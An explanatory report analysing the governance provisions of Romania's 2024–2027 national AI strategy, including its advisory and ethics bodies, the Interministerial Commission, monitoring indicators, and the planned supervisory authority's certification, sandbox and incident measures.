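# Governance provisions of Romania's national AI strategy, 2024–2027: coordination, ethics and monitoring bodies

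## 2021–2023: the drafting bodies, the advisory committee and the ethics council

Romania's National Strategy in the Field of Artificial Intelligence 2024–2027 (*Strategia Națională în domeniul Inteligenței Artificiale*, or SN-IA) is the government's plan for developing, using and overseeing AI, adopted on 11 July 2024. *Romania's National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence (SN-IA) 2024–2027* (2025), the country's entry in a policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists six general objectives: supporting education in research and training people in AI skills, developing resilient infrastructure and reusable datasets, strengthening AI research, moving its results into production, encouraging AI adoption in society, and establishing a governance system with a suitable regulatory environment. The sixth objective concerns the bodies that coordinate,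 advise on and supervise the work.

The strategy came from two public institutions. The Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digitalization (MCID, *Ministerul Cercetării, Inovării și Digitalizării*) was responsible for the government's research and digital policy, and was the coordinating ministry when the strategy was adopted. Digital policy has since moved to another ministry. The Authority for the Digitalization of Romania (ADR, *Autoritatea pentru Digitalizarea României*), an agency under MCID, ran digital projects for the state and worked with the ministry on the government's cloud platform.

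Because the government approved the strategy by government decision, an executive act, it directs state institutions but places no legal duties on companies that build or sell AI systems. According to the OECD entry, central public bodies must carry out the parts of the action plan that fall in their fields. Companies' duties come from legislation, above all the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets risk-based rules for AI systems across the Union. Tribuna Învățământului's *Strategia națională privind inteligența artificială a fost adoptată* quotes prime minister Marcel Ciolacu, who described the strategy as the framework that would underpin European funding for new technology.

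### Two drafting efforts

The strategy began in a project on innovative technology in public administration, which ADR ran with the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca using money from the European Social Fund. One of the project's activities was to write a national framework for AI. An early working paper, *Analiza abordării europene și a inițiativelor din domeniul inteligenței artificiale* (2021), covered the European approach and initiatives elsewhere. By late 2022, an outline, *Structura propunerii de Cadru Strategic Național pentru Inteligență Artificială* (2022), listed six general objectives, with governance and regulation already in sixth place.

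Autoritatea pentru Digitalizarea României's *Cadrul strategic național în domeniul inteligenței artificiale 2023-2027* (2023) is the full draft of the National Strategic Framework on AI (CSN-IA). A team of 21 named experts wrote it between July 2021 and February 2023, and the surviving version is dated 28 July 2023. The adopted strategy repeats the draft's six objectives almost word for word. The experts wrote that further regulatory steps should follow, which might settle which AI technologies to permit, what companies must disclose about their applications and the data behind them, and what resources supervision would need.

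While this team was writing, the Supreme Council of National Defence (CSAT), which the president chairs and which coordinates defence and national security, approved a second body to work on an AI strategy. Its Decision 148 of 27 September 2022 gave an interinstitutional commission, the Drafting Commission, the job of coordinating the writing of the strategy and of an action plan for carrying it out. The fullest public account of the decision is *Înființarea Comitetului Român pentru Inteligență Artificială și a Unor Inițiative*, a November 2022 memorandum by Sebastian Burduja, then minister of research. The memorandum quotes one of the decision's articles and includes a diagram that gives the commission four working groups: security; funding instruments; AI in research, industry, education and work; and AI in public administration.

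The ADR–Cluj team had been at work for fourteen months when CSAT created a commission to coordinate the same kind of document. It is not clear how the two efforts were meant to fit together. In September 2023, Senator Silvia-Monica Dinică asked what the government was planning on AI, among other digital matters. Ministerul Cercetării, Inovării și Digitalizării (MCID) answered that it was running the commission with the Presidential Administration, that the commission "will coordinate" the drafting of the strategy, and that the drafters could use the ADR–Cluj project's progress. The project team had finished writing about seven months before this answer, and its text already had the form of a strategy because the team had followed the government's standard method for such documents.

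Later accounts give the credit to ADR and Cluj. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note of 2025, traces the strategy to the draft framework, and the Drafting Commission does not appear in its history of the text. The commission may still have had some influence through MCID, which helped to run it and was also ADR's parent ministry. No available record shows what that influence was. (The commission is not the Interministerial Commission, which the adopted strategy created in 2024 to coordinate implementation.)

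### The advisory system in the November 2022 memorandum

Article 5 of CSAT's decision also required the Presidential Administration and MCID to support a structure of academics, companies and civil society groups that would inform the Drafting Commission's decisions, and it allowed MCID to pay for it. Burduja used this article as the basis for a larger, standing advisory system, with a committee at the top and councils and working groups below. The government of prime minister Nicolae Ciucă approved the memorandum on 11 November 2022, twenty months before the strategy was adopted.

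#### The Romanian Committee for AI

Burduja proposed the Romanian Committee for AI, publicly called AI România, as an umbrella for the country's AI initiatives. Its members would include representatives of the Presidential Administration, the government's general secretariat, and the ministries and agencies responsible for research, education, digitalization and national security, as well as established experts and people from universities, business and civil society. The memorandum leaves the number of seats and the balance between officials and outsiders to a ministerial order.

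The Committee could give expert opinions on the use of AI, including its ethics, consult institutions and the public, and start partnerships with international organisations. It also had to write recurring reports on progress and opportunities in AI for the Presidential Administration, the general secretariat and the main ministries, though the memorandum does not specify how often. The memorandum does not oblige recipients to follow the Committee's opinions or reply to them, but the Committee would take on other work to implement the strategy according to the Drafting Commission's decisions.

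The Committee would work under the patronage of the prime minister, but the memorandum's articles give the prime minister no task. MCID held all the practical powers. It would house the secretariat, fund the Committee's annual budget from its own, set the membership and voting rules by order, and appoint the person who ran the Committee from day to day. This arrangement is common for an advisory body and inexpensive. It also means that the ministry with the most to gain from good advice on AI policy could decide who gave that advice and how much money they had to spend.

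The memorandum gave other institutions five days to name someone to a preparatory group, the group 25 days to propose rules, and the minister 30 days to issue the order. It also gave MCID 60 days to set up a website as a point of contact for Romanian experts at home and abroad.

#### The Scientific and Ethics Council

The memorandum placed a Scientific and Ethics Council under the Committee. Its members would be internationally known Romanian specialists, both at home and in the diaspora, with contributions from foreign experts. The Council would support a research agenda with priorities for basic and applied work. It would also identify and publish rules and documents to secure ethical practice in AI, and bring Romania into line with international standards on ethics and trust.

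The memorandum describes the council's authority differently in different places. Under the main text, the council would *gira* (vouch for or endorse) high-level decisions on AI, which could mean that such decisions needed its approval. The diagram describes an advisory board that proposes official opinions on AI ethics, but it also mentions supervision. The articles at the end, where a power of approval would be expected, contain none and leave the council's structure and duties to the Committee's rules. The advisory reading is much more likely, and the ministry adopted it when it launched the council.

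#### The Education Council, the working groups and the Hub

The AI Education Council was to propose a single approach to teaching digital skills, especially AI skills, in schools, universities and adult training. The memorandum does not list the council's members, but it provides for the council to work with joint groups of MCID and the Ministry of Education, and with groups involving companies and non-governmental organisations, which would design courses and retraining programmes. The Ministry of Education kept the power to change curricula.

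The working groups had a looser structure, and MCID could create and change them as the field developed. State officials could join, but most members were to be academics and people from private companies. The memorandum names two existing initiatives as models, the Romanian AI Days and the round tables of a private group, RePatriot AI. The groups would meet regularly and send analyses and recommendations to the Romanian AI Hub, and they could also supply reports to the Drafting Commission, but neither body had to act on what it received.

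Unlike these bodies, the Hub had money and projects. It was a research and technology-transfer programme that MCID had entered in an EU-supported funding programme for more than €52 million, at first with a consortium of four universities. In the memorandum's diagram, the Hub carries out specific projects arising from the strategy's recommendations, under a board of academics, business people and other institutions that would form once the financing was in place. According to the OECD, a larger consortium of seven universities and eight small and medium-sized firms is now running the Hub from March 2025 to the end of 2029 with €65.25 million. It is a research project, however, and gives the government no means of supervising AI.

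### What MCID set up in 2023

The 30-day deadline for the ministerial order fell in December 2022, and Burduja signed it about five months late. In *Romania will have a committee for artificial intelligence*, Năstase (2023) reported on 5 May 2023 that the order had appeared in Romania's Official Gazette. The order made the Committee an advisory body and divided its members into four areas: academia and research, private business, the public sector, and civil society. Năstase does not name the members.

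The mission had also become narrower, at least as the ministry's press release described it. The memorandum described an umbrella over the whole AI governance system, with reports going to the presidency and the general secretariat. In the press release, the mission was to support MCID with proposals on how to regulate, coordinate, monitor and evaluate AI activities, so monitoring was included only as a subject for advice.

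The Scientific and Ethics Council followed on 24 May 2023. *Romania has a Scientific and Ethics Council in Artificial Intelligence* (Năstase, 2023) and *Romania sets up AI Scientific and Ethics Council* (Marica) both drew on the ministry's announcement. Half the members were women and about a third came from the diaspora. Burduja mentioned specialists from Stanford, Berkeley and Cambridge as well as from Romanian universities, and wanted to add people from business research. The council would advise the government and national authorities on the responsible use of AI, propose regulation, and give opinions on bias, data security, the use of AI in security, privacy and civil liberties. Neither report names any members, which is a little odd because the council's authority was supposed to rest on their reputations.

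On the same occasion, Burduja said that the ministry still had to bring the Committee and the Education Council into operation, although both formally exist. *AI Education Council* (2025), another entry in the OECD's database, lists the council as non-binding and active since 2023. It describes functions ranging from advice on school and university curricula to teacher training, but records no meetings, recommendations or courses.

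There is little evidence of these bodies at work. Web searches turn up no meetings of the Committee, but this is weak evidence of inactivity, because an advisory body inside a ministry can meet for years without putting its minutes online. The OECD describes the Committee and both councils in the present tense, as bodies that provide input and advice, but its note is based on a survey and interviews from 2024 of member states' activities and cites no specific opinion or report from any of the three. In *Romania*, a chapter by researchers at the Romanian Academy's AI institute and two technical universities, Păun, Păiș and colleagues (2026) still count "a Council of Research and Ethics in AI" among the country's assets. They report nothing that it has done, and their description of the institutional framework includes ADR and its working groups on AI and big data but not the Committee. Because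 they work in Romanian AI research, they would probably notice a busy national committee. However, their chapter is short and mostly about research and teaching, and the ethics council may have given opinions that it had no reason to cover.

The Romanian AI Coalition, another advisory body, was planned later and is not in the 2022 memorandum. It would be a forum of companies, start-ups, venture capital investors, non-governmental organisations and others to support the strategy's implementation. In 2025 the OECD still described it as "envisioned", and its formation remains unconfirmed.

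### The public consultation, 2023–2024

The ADR–Cluj team finished the draft framework after one round of consultation and included a subsection on the views collected. A second round began in September 2023 under a new minister of research, Bogdan Ivan. At the public presentation of the draft, Ivan promised consultations with all interested parties and adoption by the government in December, according to the education news site Edupedu.

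According to DataGuidance's *Romania* (2024), MCID announced on 1 February 2024 that it had published the strategy and the draft government decision to approve it. By then the document had changed from a "framework" for 2023–2027 to a "strategy" for 2024–2027. The government adopted it in July, seven months after Ivan's December target.

The clearest sign that the Romanian Committee for AI was active comes from the day the strategy was adopted. The government's spokesman, Mihai Constantin, said that the government had analysed the proposals of the Committee and other organisations and integrated them into the final version (Lupășteanu, 2024, *Gov't approves National Strategy on artificial intelligence*). The written statement in Tribuna Învățământului adds that the analysis was thorough. If this is right, the Committee agreed on some proposals and submitted them.

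Neither statement identifies a proposal, so they do not show whether the Committee got a governance body changed, a measure added or a few sentences reworded. Comparing the July 2023 draft with the adopted strategy would show what changed but not who requested it, since ministries, companies and associations could all comment in the same months. The Committee's own submission would resolve this, but neither the spokesman nor the written statement indicated where to find it.

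## July 2024: the Interministerial Commission and the monitoring procedure

The government approved SN-IA on 11 July 2024 by Government Decision 832/2024. Bakos (2025) gives the decision number in a footnote to a country profile of Romania, but misprints the year as 2004. The strategy's table of responsible institutions lists 129 measures, spread across ministries and agencies that mostly do not answer to one another. To coordinate this work, the strategy provides for an Interministerial Commission for the Coordination of the Implementation of SN-IA.

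### Who sits on the Commission

The Commission brings together representatives of 34 central public institutions to monitor and facilitate implementation, according to the OECD database entry, *Romania's National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence (SN-IA) 2024–2027*. It can presumably follow the institutions' progress on the action plan and press those that fall behind. Neither the OECD entry nor the government's statement at adoption describes any power to give a member institution orders, reallocate its funds or penalise it for missing a deadline.

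According to the OECD's country note, the commission's members come from the institutions responsible for parts of the strategy and from elsewhere in the public administration. The strategy's table names 16 ministries and about 15 other central bodies, which is roughly consistent with a total of 34. The table includes the Ministry of Education, the Competition Council, the health insurance fund, the public procurement agency and the Romanian Intelligence Service, the domestic intelligence agency, which shares responsibility for two measures on defence and security. It also names bodies outside the central state, such as the regional development agencies and the national standards association, so responsibility for a measure does not guarantee a seat on the commission.

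According to the government's statement, reproduced in Tribuna Învățământului, the minister of research, innovation and digitalization is the Commission's president. According to the less specific OECD entry, "a high-ranking representative of the Ministry" chairs the meetings. Both could be true if the minister is president but a state secretary, the rank below minister, often chairs the meetings. The difference would matter to the other members, because a state secretary has little standing to press the minister of another ministry.

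### From the prime minister to a line minister

The July 2023 draft provided for a more senior body. In chapter 9, Autoritatea pentru Digitalizarea României and its university partner proposed an interministerial committee under the prime minister, because they thought coordination had to be "at the highest level". Its members would be ministers or state secretaries representing the government bodies, along with people from universities and business. The committee would have a secretariat from MCID and ADR and would meet every quarter and whenever else necessary. The draft also suggested that the government could more easily extend the remit of a committee on e-government and red tape that had existed since 2021.

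In the adopted version, the Commission still draws its members from many state bodies but has a less senior chair. The government gave no reason for this change in its statement at adoption. Academics and companies are no longer members, since all 34 seats belong to central public institutions, but the Romanian Committee for AI remained available for outside advice. According to the OECD, ADR still supports the Commission's work; this role is probably some form of the secretariat proposed in the draft. It is unclear whether the adopted version kept the quarterly meetings and the minimum rank for members.

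The main argument for having a line minister as chair is that a minister would give the work more attention. A prime minister chairs many committees and could easily postpone a quarterly meeting on AI. MCID had staff who knew the subject, and it had a strong interest in the outcome because it shares responsibility for 77 of the 129 measures. The minister can start following up on those measures inside the ministry.

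The other 52 measures are harder. MCID has no part in four of the five health measures or in 11 of the 13 measures on training AI specialists, which belong mainly to the Ministry of Education and the rectors' council. Romania's prime minister leads the government and coordinates its members, but ministers are equal in rank. If the Ministry of Education falls behind schedule, the research minister can ask it to speed up, and after that can only raise the matter with the prime minister.

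Funding raises the same problem. The drafters expected their committee to find extra resources when an objective was slipping. The Ministry of Finance shares responsibility for 16 measures, most of them about funding. A prime minister chairing the committee could have settled a dispute with the ministry immediately, but the Commission's president has to negotiate. On the day the strategy was adopted, Prime Minister Ciolacu wanted state institutions, above all the tax authority, to use AI quickly and widely in risk analysis and public tenders. But the tax authority belongs to the Ministry of Finance, so MCID's minister had no power over it.

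The Commission's president also has a conflict of interest, because they lead the monitoring of a programme in which their own ministry is responsible for three in every five measures. A prime minister would not be neutral either, but would have less at stake in any one ministry's results.

A line minister was probably a better choice for routine work but a worse one for settling disagreements between ministries, which are a large part of the reason for having an interministerial body. The government has since moved some coordination back to the centre. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Digitalizarea administrației, coordonată de la Palatul Victoria*, reported in October 2026 that Victoria Palace, the seat of government, would coordinate the digitalization of public administration and that ADR would receive wider powers over AI. This is closer to the 2023 draft than to the July 2024 arrangement, although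 it concerns digitalization in general.

### The reporting cycle

Chapter 9 of the draft also describes how the committee would check whether the strategy was working. The adopted strategy keeps the first step almost word for word. The responsible institutions collect and interpret data on their actions and send it to the coordinators of thematic groups, in the formats and by the deadlines set in a monitoring methodology. The OECD confirms in a note that the adopted strategy has indicators with intermediate targets for 2025 and final targets for 2027, and in a database entry that the government plans an evaluation. The other details come from the July 2023 draft, and the adopted procedure may differ.

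Under the draft, the committee had 30 days from the strategy's approval to adopt its own rules, a work plan and the monitoring tools. If the adopted text kept this deadline, it fell on 10 August 2024. The monitoring tools included report templates, a mechanism for collecting data, and specifications for hiring outside evaluators. More detailed plans would follow under the main action plan, drawing on projects ministries had proposed during consultation.

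The cycle uses three kinds of indicator. Output indicators record what an institution has directly produced, such as a guide or a training programme. Result indicators track the strategy's specific objectives, and impact indicators track its six general objectives.

Every six months, each responsible institution would report its progress. A thematic working group, whose members the committee chose, would analyse the data, draft a monitoring report and propose what to do next. The report would compare targets with progress for each measure, objective and institution, and give short explanations. A purpose-built online platform would store the figures and draw the charts. The report for the first half of the year would cover outputs only, and the report for the second half would add results. The committee would approve each report and could decide to step up work in a particular area. (In one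 sentence the drafters call these reports quarterly, which looks like a slip, since the institutions send data only twice a year.)

Once a year, independent bodies would evaluate the strategy using all three kinds of indicator. They would answer a set list of questions about whether the measures were having their intended effects, and propose corrections. The committee would approve the evaluation and send it to the Government for approval, after which it would become public. Monitoring reports would become public once the committee approved them.

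This division of labour is sensible, because the people doing the work report on it and outsiders evaluate it. But the committee writes the specifications for the evaluators' contract and approves their findings, and the draft sets no deadline for the Government's own approval. A critical evaluation could therefore be delayed for months without anyone formally suppressing it.

The national AI strategy acknowledges that AI use in Romania will be hard to measure. It expects a gap between how much AI people think the country uses and how much it actually uses, and it calls for monitoring that separates pilot projects from working systems. In medicine, for example, it says that many projects set out to develop AI for doctors but nobody uses the product afterwards, which a simple count of projects would miss.

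### What the governance indicators measure

The July 2023 draft has four indicators for the sixth general objective, governance and regulation. The OECD confirms the two target years for the adopted strategy but not the indicators' values.

| Indicator | Baseline | 2025 target | 2027 target | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the Government AI Readiness index | 56 (2021) | None | 53 | Oxford Insights |
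| Total annual investment in AI | $196 million (2019) | $300 million | $400 million | AI Watch |
| Certified AI applications | None | 0 | 200 | Future supervisory authority |
| Accredited AI auditors | None | 0 | 50 | Future supervisory authority |

The readiness index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks countries by how well prepared their governments are to use AI. Romania came 55th in 2019, 52nd in 2020, 56th in 2021 and 58th in 2022. The country's target for 2027 is one place below its 2020 rank. Romania could also improve its institutions and still fall in the ranking if other countries improved theirs faster.

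The strategy's only result indicator for the specific objective of providing a governance framework is investment, which does not measure governance. The figure combines public and private spending on infrastructure, staff and other costs, and it could double in a year when the Commission never met. The strategy already has a separate investment indicator under the second general objective, infrastructure and data, where it makes more sense. The target is also not very demanding. Reaching $300 million by 2025 would take growth of a little over 7 percent a year from the 2019 figure, whereas investment grew by about 21 percent between 2018 and 2019.

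The numbers of certified applications and accredited auditors are better indicators, because a country needs rules, assessors and a regulator before it can certify anything. A rising count would be evidence that these exist, but not that the assessors were competent or careful.

The intermediate targets are the bigger problem. Romania could meet the 2025 targets for applications and auditors by doing nothing, because both are zero, and the readiness rank has no 2025 target. Of the four indicators, only investment could reveal a shortfall halfway through the strategy, and it is the least related to governance.

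Under the draft, the public institutions named as sources must calculate the indicators and send them to the committee or include them in published reports. This works for school or university statistics, which Romanian bodies collect anyway, but not for figures from Oxford Insights or AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service. Neither has a duty to report to a Romanian committee, so someone in a thematic group would have to look up their figures. AI Watch's figures were already old, since the investment total the drafters were using in 2023 was for 2019. The National Institute of Statistics could help with particular indicators if the committee asked.

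The numbers for applications and auditors were to come from the supervisory authority, which did not yet exist. Officials were still working on the choice of regulators in March 2026, the date of a memorandum by ANCOM, the communications regulator, on designating authorities under the EU AI Act (*Desemnarea autorităților naționale competente și stabilirea punctului național unic de contact*, 2026). So when the government adopted the strategy, no existing Romanian institution was responsible for producing any of the four numbers.

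The Commission would have learned more from simpler indicators. From its own records, it could have counted the institutions that reported on time, the monitoring reports it published and the months that passed before Romania had a regulator. The strategy does leave room for better indicators, since measure 6.1.4 calls for a system of indicators specific to AI. MCID and the same authority, which did not yet exist, are responsible for that measure.

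### One measure through the cycle

Measure 6.2.2, a register of certified AI applications, can illustrate how the draft's monitoring procedure would have worked in 2025, because the measure appears in both the draft and the adopted strategy and has a matching indicator. The register was meant to supplement an expected EU register by making applications developed or certified in Romania easier to find. The table in the adopted strategy assigns the work to MCID and the National AI Supervisory Authority.

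In the summer, MCID's successor in digital policy would report on the first half of the year. It might say that staff had written the register's specifications or that the website was ready. It would need an output indicator to report against. The draft's list of measures has none for the register, so the indicator would have to come from the action plan or the monitoring methodology. The supervisory authority, the other responsible institution, would not send anything.

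The thematic group would compare this with the plan and quickly find that the register has nothing to list without a regulator, because under the draft the regulator accredits the centres that certify applications. The group could propose that the Commission ask the Government to choose a regulator. The Commission could pass the request on, but the draft leaves the decision to the Government, which could either create a new body or give the duties to an existing one.

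The report for the second half of the year would add the result indicator. Because the target is zero, the measure would appear to be on schedule even though Romania would have no certified applications.

The independent evaluators would have more freedom. They could point out that a target of zero hides the delay, and they could check whether 200 certified applications by 2027 was ever realistic. The draft allows a rough test, because it cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of existing applications would need compulsory certification. At that rate, 200 compulsory certificates imply between 1,300 and 4,000 applications. The draft's goal is 300 firms developing AI in Romania by 2027, so each would need between four and thirteen applications on average. A 2022 study of start-ups, also cited in the draft, found that small firms expected a third to a half of AI systems to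 count as high-risk, which would reduce the total to between 400 and 600 applications. Voluntary certification would reduce it further. The target looks unrealistic on the Commission's estimate but possible on the start-up study's, provided that certification starts in time.

The evaluation would then go to the Commission and on to the Government, which would have to approve the findings before the public could read them. The main finding would be that the register was empty because the Government had not chosen a regulator.

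## July 2024: ethics, risk and the planned supervisory authority

The register of certified applications was one of many measures that could not start until a regulator existed. SN-IA assigns most of its work on ethics and risk to the National AI Supervisory Authority, which its table of responsible institutions always lists as an entity still "to be defined/created". The principles behind that work were more firmly established, because SN-IA takes nearly all of them from two international texts.

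### The principles

Autoritatea pentru Digitalizarea României and the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca drew on the 2019 OECD AI Principles, which consist of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. They combined these with the seven requirements in the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group on AI published the same year. After a trial with more than 350 participants, the group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and users. The July 2023 draft adopts all seven requirements and adds seven principles of its own, which overlap heavily with them.

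| Principle in the July 2023 draft | OECD AI Principles | EU expert group's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights and democratic values | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Privacy and data governance (in part) |
| Human-centred, inclusive, non-discriminatory and impartial AI | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Human agency and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
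| Diversity, equal opportunities and gender equality | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (in part) | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Transparency and trust | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Robustness, security and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
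| Partnership | None, but one recommendation to governments covers international co-operation | None |
| None | Sustainable development | Societal and environmental well-being |

According to *Romania's National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence (SN-IA) 2024–2027*, the adopted strategy is in line with the OECD principles and EU requirements. That entry does not list the strategy's own principles, so their final wording may differ from the draft's.

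The draft's first principle is close to a translation of the OECD's, including the mention of internationally recognised labour rights. The transparency principle is the most demanding. Under it, people should be able to trace the data behind a system, get an explanation of its technical process and the reasoning behind its decisions, and contest any decision that affects their lives. Developers of large neural networks often cannot explain reliably why a system produced a particular answer, so a public body that applied this principle literally would have to avoid using such systems to make decisions about individuals.

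The partnership principle commits Romania to original projects and international alliances. Unlike the other principles, it is a foreign policy aim and gives developers nothing to build or check. The environment has no principle of its own, though the document lists sustainable development as a general purpose and includes the EU requirement on well-being along with the other six. The adopted strategy does provide for an open database on the state of Romania's environment (5.2.12), participation in European projects to design low-power AI chips (5.2.13), and support for international partnerships on AI for green energy and recycling (5.2.14).

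The adopted text is slightly weaker on data governance than the draft. The draft would have funded projects to assess the quality and ethics of datasets and to monitor their use. The adopted strategy's table omits this measure but keeps measures on publishing and reusing data.

### The measures and who must carry them out

The adopted strategy assigns its main measures on ethics and risk to these institutions:

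| Measure | Responsible institutions |
|---|---|
| 3.3.2 Guide to ethical innovation | MCID, Ministry of Justice, AI Hub, Supervisory Authority |
| 6.1.1 Governance framework under the EU AI Act and other rules | MCID, ADR |
| 6.1.8 Study of AI's impact on work, public administration and society | Supervisory Authority, MCID, Ministry of Labour |
| 6.1.13 Alignment with OECD developments in AI regulation | Supervisory Authority, Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
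| 6.2.1 Centres for certification and conformity assessment | Supervisory Authority, national standards association |
| 6.2.2–6.2.3 Registers of certified applications and of assessors | Supervisory Authority, MCID |
| 6.2.6 Procedures for regulatory sandboxes | Supervisory Authority, MCID, AI Hub |
| 6.2.7 Analysis of possible sandboxes | MCID |
| 6.2.8 Participation in sandboxes elsewhere in the EU | Supervisory Authority |
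| 6.2.9 Vouchers for using sandboxes | Supervisory Authority, MCID, Ministry of Finance |
| 6.2.10 Tools and metrics for assessing the impact of algorithms | Supervisory Authority, MCID, AI Hub |
| 6.2.11 Catalogue of incidents caused by AI systems | Supervisory Authority |
| 6.2.12 Disinformation centre | Supervisory Authority, MCID, National Audiovisual Council, Ministry of Internal Affairs |

The guide to ethical innovation is the only measure specifically about AI ethics. The Scientific and Ethics Council, which MCID launched in May 2023, has no part in writing it and does not appear in the table.

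Measure 6.1.1 matters most because it covers the creation of the institutions. A footnote to the draft listed seven bodies for the state to consider: a regulator, AI coordination offices in the relevant ministries, a scientific council, the AI Hub, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, a centre for trustworthy AI to help companies, and a centre to help public bodies share data and evaluate AI systems. The draft described creating them as a precondition for every other governance measure. MCID and ADR could prepare proposals, but neither could set up a regulator without the Government.

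#### Certification

Under measure 6.2.1, accredited centres would carry out conformity assessments, checking whether a system meets legal requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, logging, accuracy and robustness, among others. The draft allows both public and private centres and suggests accrediting them for particular technologies or fields, such as AI in the legal system. A certificate could cover the system, the data behind it, or the user who sets its parameters, since poorly chosen settings can make a sound system produce bad results.

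The register of assessors would help developers find someone qualified. But in 2023 Romania's official list of occupations had no entry for an AI auditor, so the state also had to define the job and train people for it. Measure 6.2.5 adds vouchers towards the cost of assessment. These were meant for small firms, on the assumption that large ones would recover the cost through greater trust in their products and a certificate valid across the EU.

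The centres may have less work than the drafters expected. The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and education assess their own compliance. It requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need it under other EU laws. Voluntary certification could make up some of the shortfall if customers value it.

#### Sandboxes

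A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a product that existing law makes difficult to sell or use. According to the draft, each trial would be limited in time and place, and the regulator would monitor the results. Officials would then use those results to assess the product's risks and propose changes to the law. Measure 6.2.7 lists autonomous vehicles, finance, health, agriculture, robots and public administration as possible fields.

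To receive a voucher under the draft, a firm would have to show that its product was ready for real-world testing, identify the rules that hindered it, and explain how customers or society would benefit. The conditions do not include proof that the trial would be safe, which the regulator would presumably have to request separately. Several laws would also need "experimentation clauses" to permit the trials, so the sandboxes depended on parliament as well as on the Supervisory Authority. MCID could write the analysis under measure 6.2.7 immediately because it is the only institution responsible.

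#### Incidents, disinformation and monitoring

The drafters modelled the incident catalogue on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. A national version could help a hospital or a city hall learn from another institution's failure. Its value would depend on who reported incidents, and the strategy cannot oblige companies to report them.

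The disinformation centre would be named after AI4Media, an EU-funded research network on AI and the media, and would supply tools for monitoring disinformation in Romanian. The draft also proposed games to teach children and teenagers to recognise false news. The adopted strategy adds the Ministry of Internal Affairs to the responsible institutions, alongside the broadcasting regulator. This could help trace organised campaigns, but it involves the ministry in charge of the police in monitoring public speech, and the measure itself contains no safeguard for freedom of expression.

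The impact study under measure 6.1.8 would need periodic updates, although the table sets no interval. Under measure 6.1.13, Romanian representatives would join OECD working groups on AI and assess how far the country follows the organisation's policies. The drafters noted that some of this work, such as cooperation with the OECD's AI policy observatory, could begin before Romania joined the organisation.

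### Impact assessment in public procurement

Measure 6.2.10 calls only for tools and metrics to evaluate the impact of algorithms. In a footnote to the July 2023 draft, Autoritatea pentru Digitalizarea României proposed a guide to algorithmic and human-rights impact assessments in public administration, and suggested that institutions might have to complete a human-rights assessment before buying an AI system. An algorithmic impact assessment examines what a system does and what happens when it makes mistakes, while a human-rights impact assessment starts with the people affected and examines which of their rights the system could harm.

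Measure 5.1.3 includes social assistance among its example fields for AI in public administration. Suppose a city hall wants software to rank applications for this assistance. Before publishing a tender, its staff would describe the decision, the data and the applicants. They would ask how often the software might wrongly move someone down the list, whether this would happen more to some groups, such as Roma families or people with disabilities, and how quickly an official could correct a mistake. The harm from a long wait for food or heating money is hard to repair, so the city hall might decide to use the software only to flag urgent cases, or to drop the project.

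If the project went ahead, the findings would shape the tender. Measure 5.1.8 provides for standard tender documents and specifications that all institutions could reuse. The draft suggests including performance metrics, privacy protection from the design stage, transparency clauses and a right for an accredited auditor to examine the data and models. It also proposes that buyers give priority to open algorithms. For the city hall, this could mean requiring separate error rates for different groups of applicants and refusing a supplier who would not let an auditor examine the model.

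The assessment would have to continue after the purchase, because both the applicants and the rules on benefits change. The draft strategy proposed a guide to monitoring contracts, since buying AI does not end with a successful tender. The adopted strategy instead adds this material to the procurement agency's existing online guide.

The proposal does not specify who would review the city hall's assessment or what result would stop a purchase. Without an outside reviewer, an institution that had already chosen its software could easily write an assessment to justify it. The Supervisory Authority would be the natural reviewer, but MCID, ADR and the procurement agency could write the standard documents under measure 5.1.8 without its involvement.

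The EU AI Act now partly overlaps with the draft. It requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI in sensitive fields. The draft's assessment would come earlier, before the institution had spent money or signed a contract, when it would be much easier to reject the system.

### How much depended on the Supervisory Authority

The adopted strategy names the Supervisory Authority in 23 measures. Of these, 18 are among the 26 measures under Objective 6, on governance and regulation, and they include 11 of the 12 on regulation and standards. The other five, under other objectives, are the ethics guide and four measures on facilities for testing AI products.

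Some of the 18 governance measures depend more on the Supervisory Authority than others. MCID shares responsibility for 12 of them, so the ministry could at least begin the work. The standards association or the Ministry of Foreign Affairs shares responsibility for three more. The Supervisory Authority alone is responsible for the remaining three: the incident catalogue, participation in other EU sandboxes, and a list of national problems for which the state would support AI solutions. Until the Government chose a regulator, nobody was responsible for these three.

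The strategy also gives the Supervisory Authority a strange mixture of jobs. Seven of its 18 governance measures involve statistics, research or representation, including an annual map of AI in Romania and an ontology of AI skills (a structured vocabulary for matching specialists with jobs). It would help fund firms' certification and sandbox trials while supervising the market they sell in. Regulators often give advice and run sandboxes, but one that also supports the development of AI products has a reason to be lenient when those products go wrong.

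### A new body or an existing one

In the draft's chapter on expected results, the drafters considered how the choice between a new regulator and an existing one would affect the budget. A new body would need money for its set-up, and then for salaries, goods and services, information campaigns, membership of international organisations, and events. The drafters gave no cost estimate for either option.

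The saving from using an existing institution is probably smaller than this list implies. A data protection or telecommunications regulator would still have to explain the new rules to companies and hire people who understood AI. It would save mainly on setting up the organisation and shared services such as accounting and legal support. It could also start sooner, which may matter more than the money saved.

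The chapter on legal changes leans towards a new body. It recommends creating the body in 2024 in a reduced form, able to monitor the market, take part in sandboxes and accredit assessment centres, and expanding it as the Romanian AI industry grows. This would have limited the initial cost and given the strategy the single institution that its table assumes.

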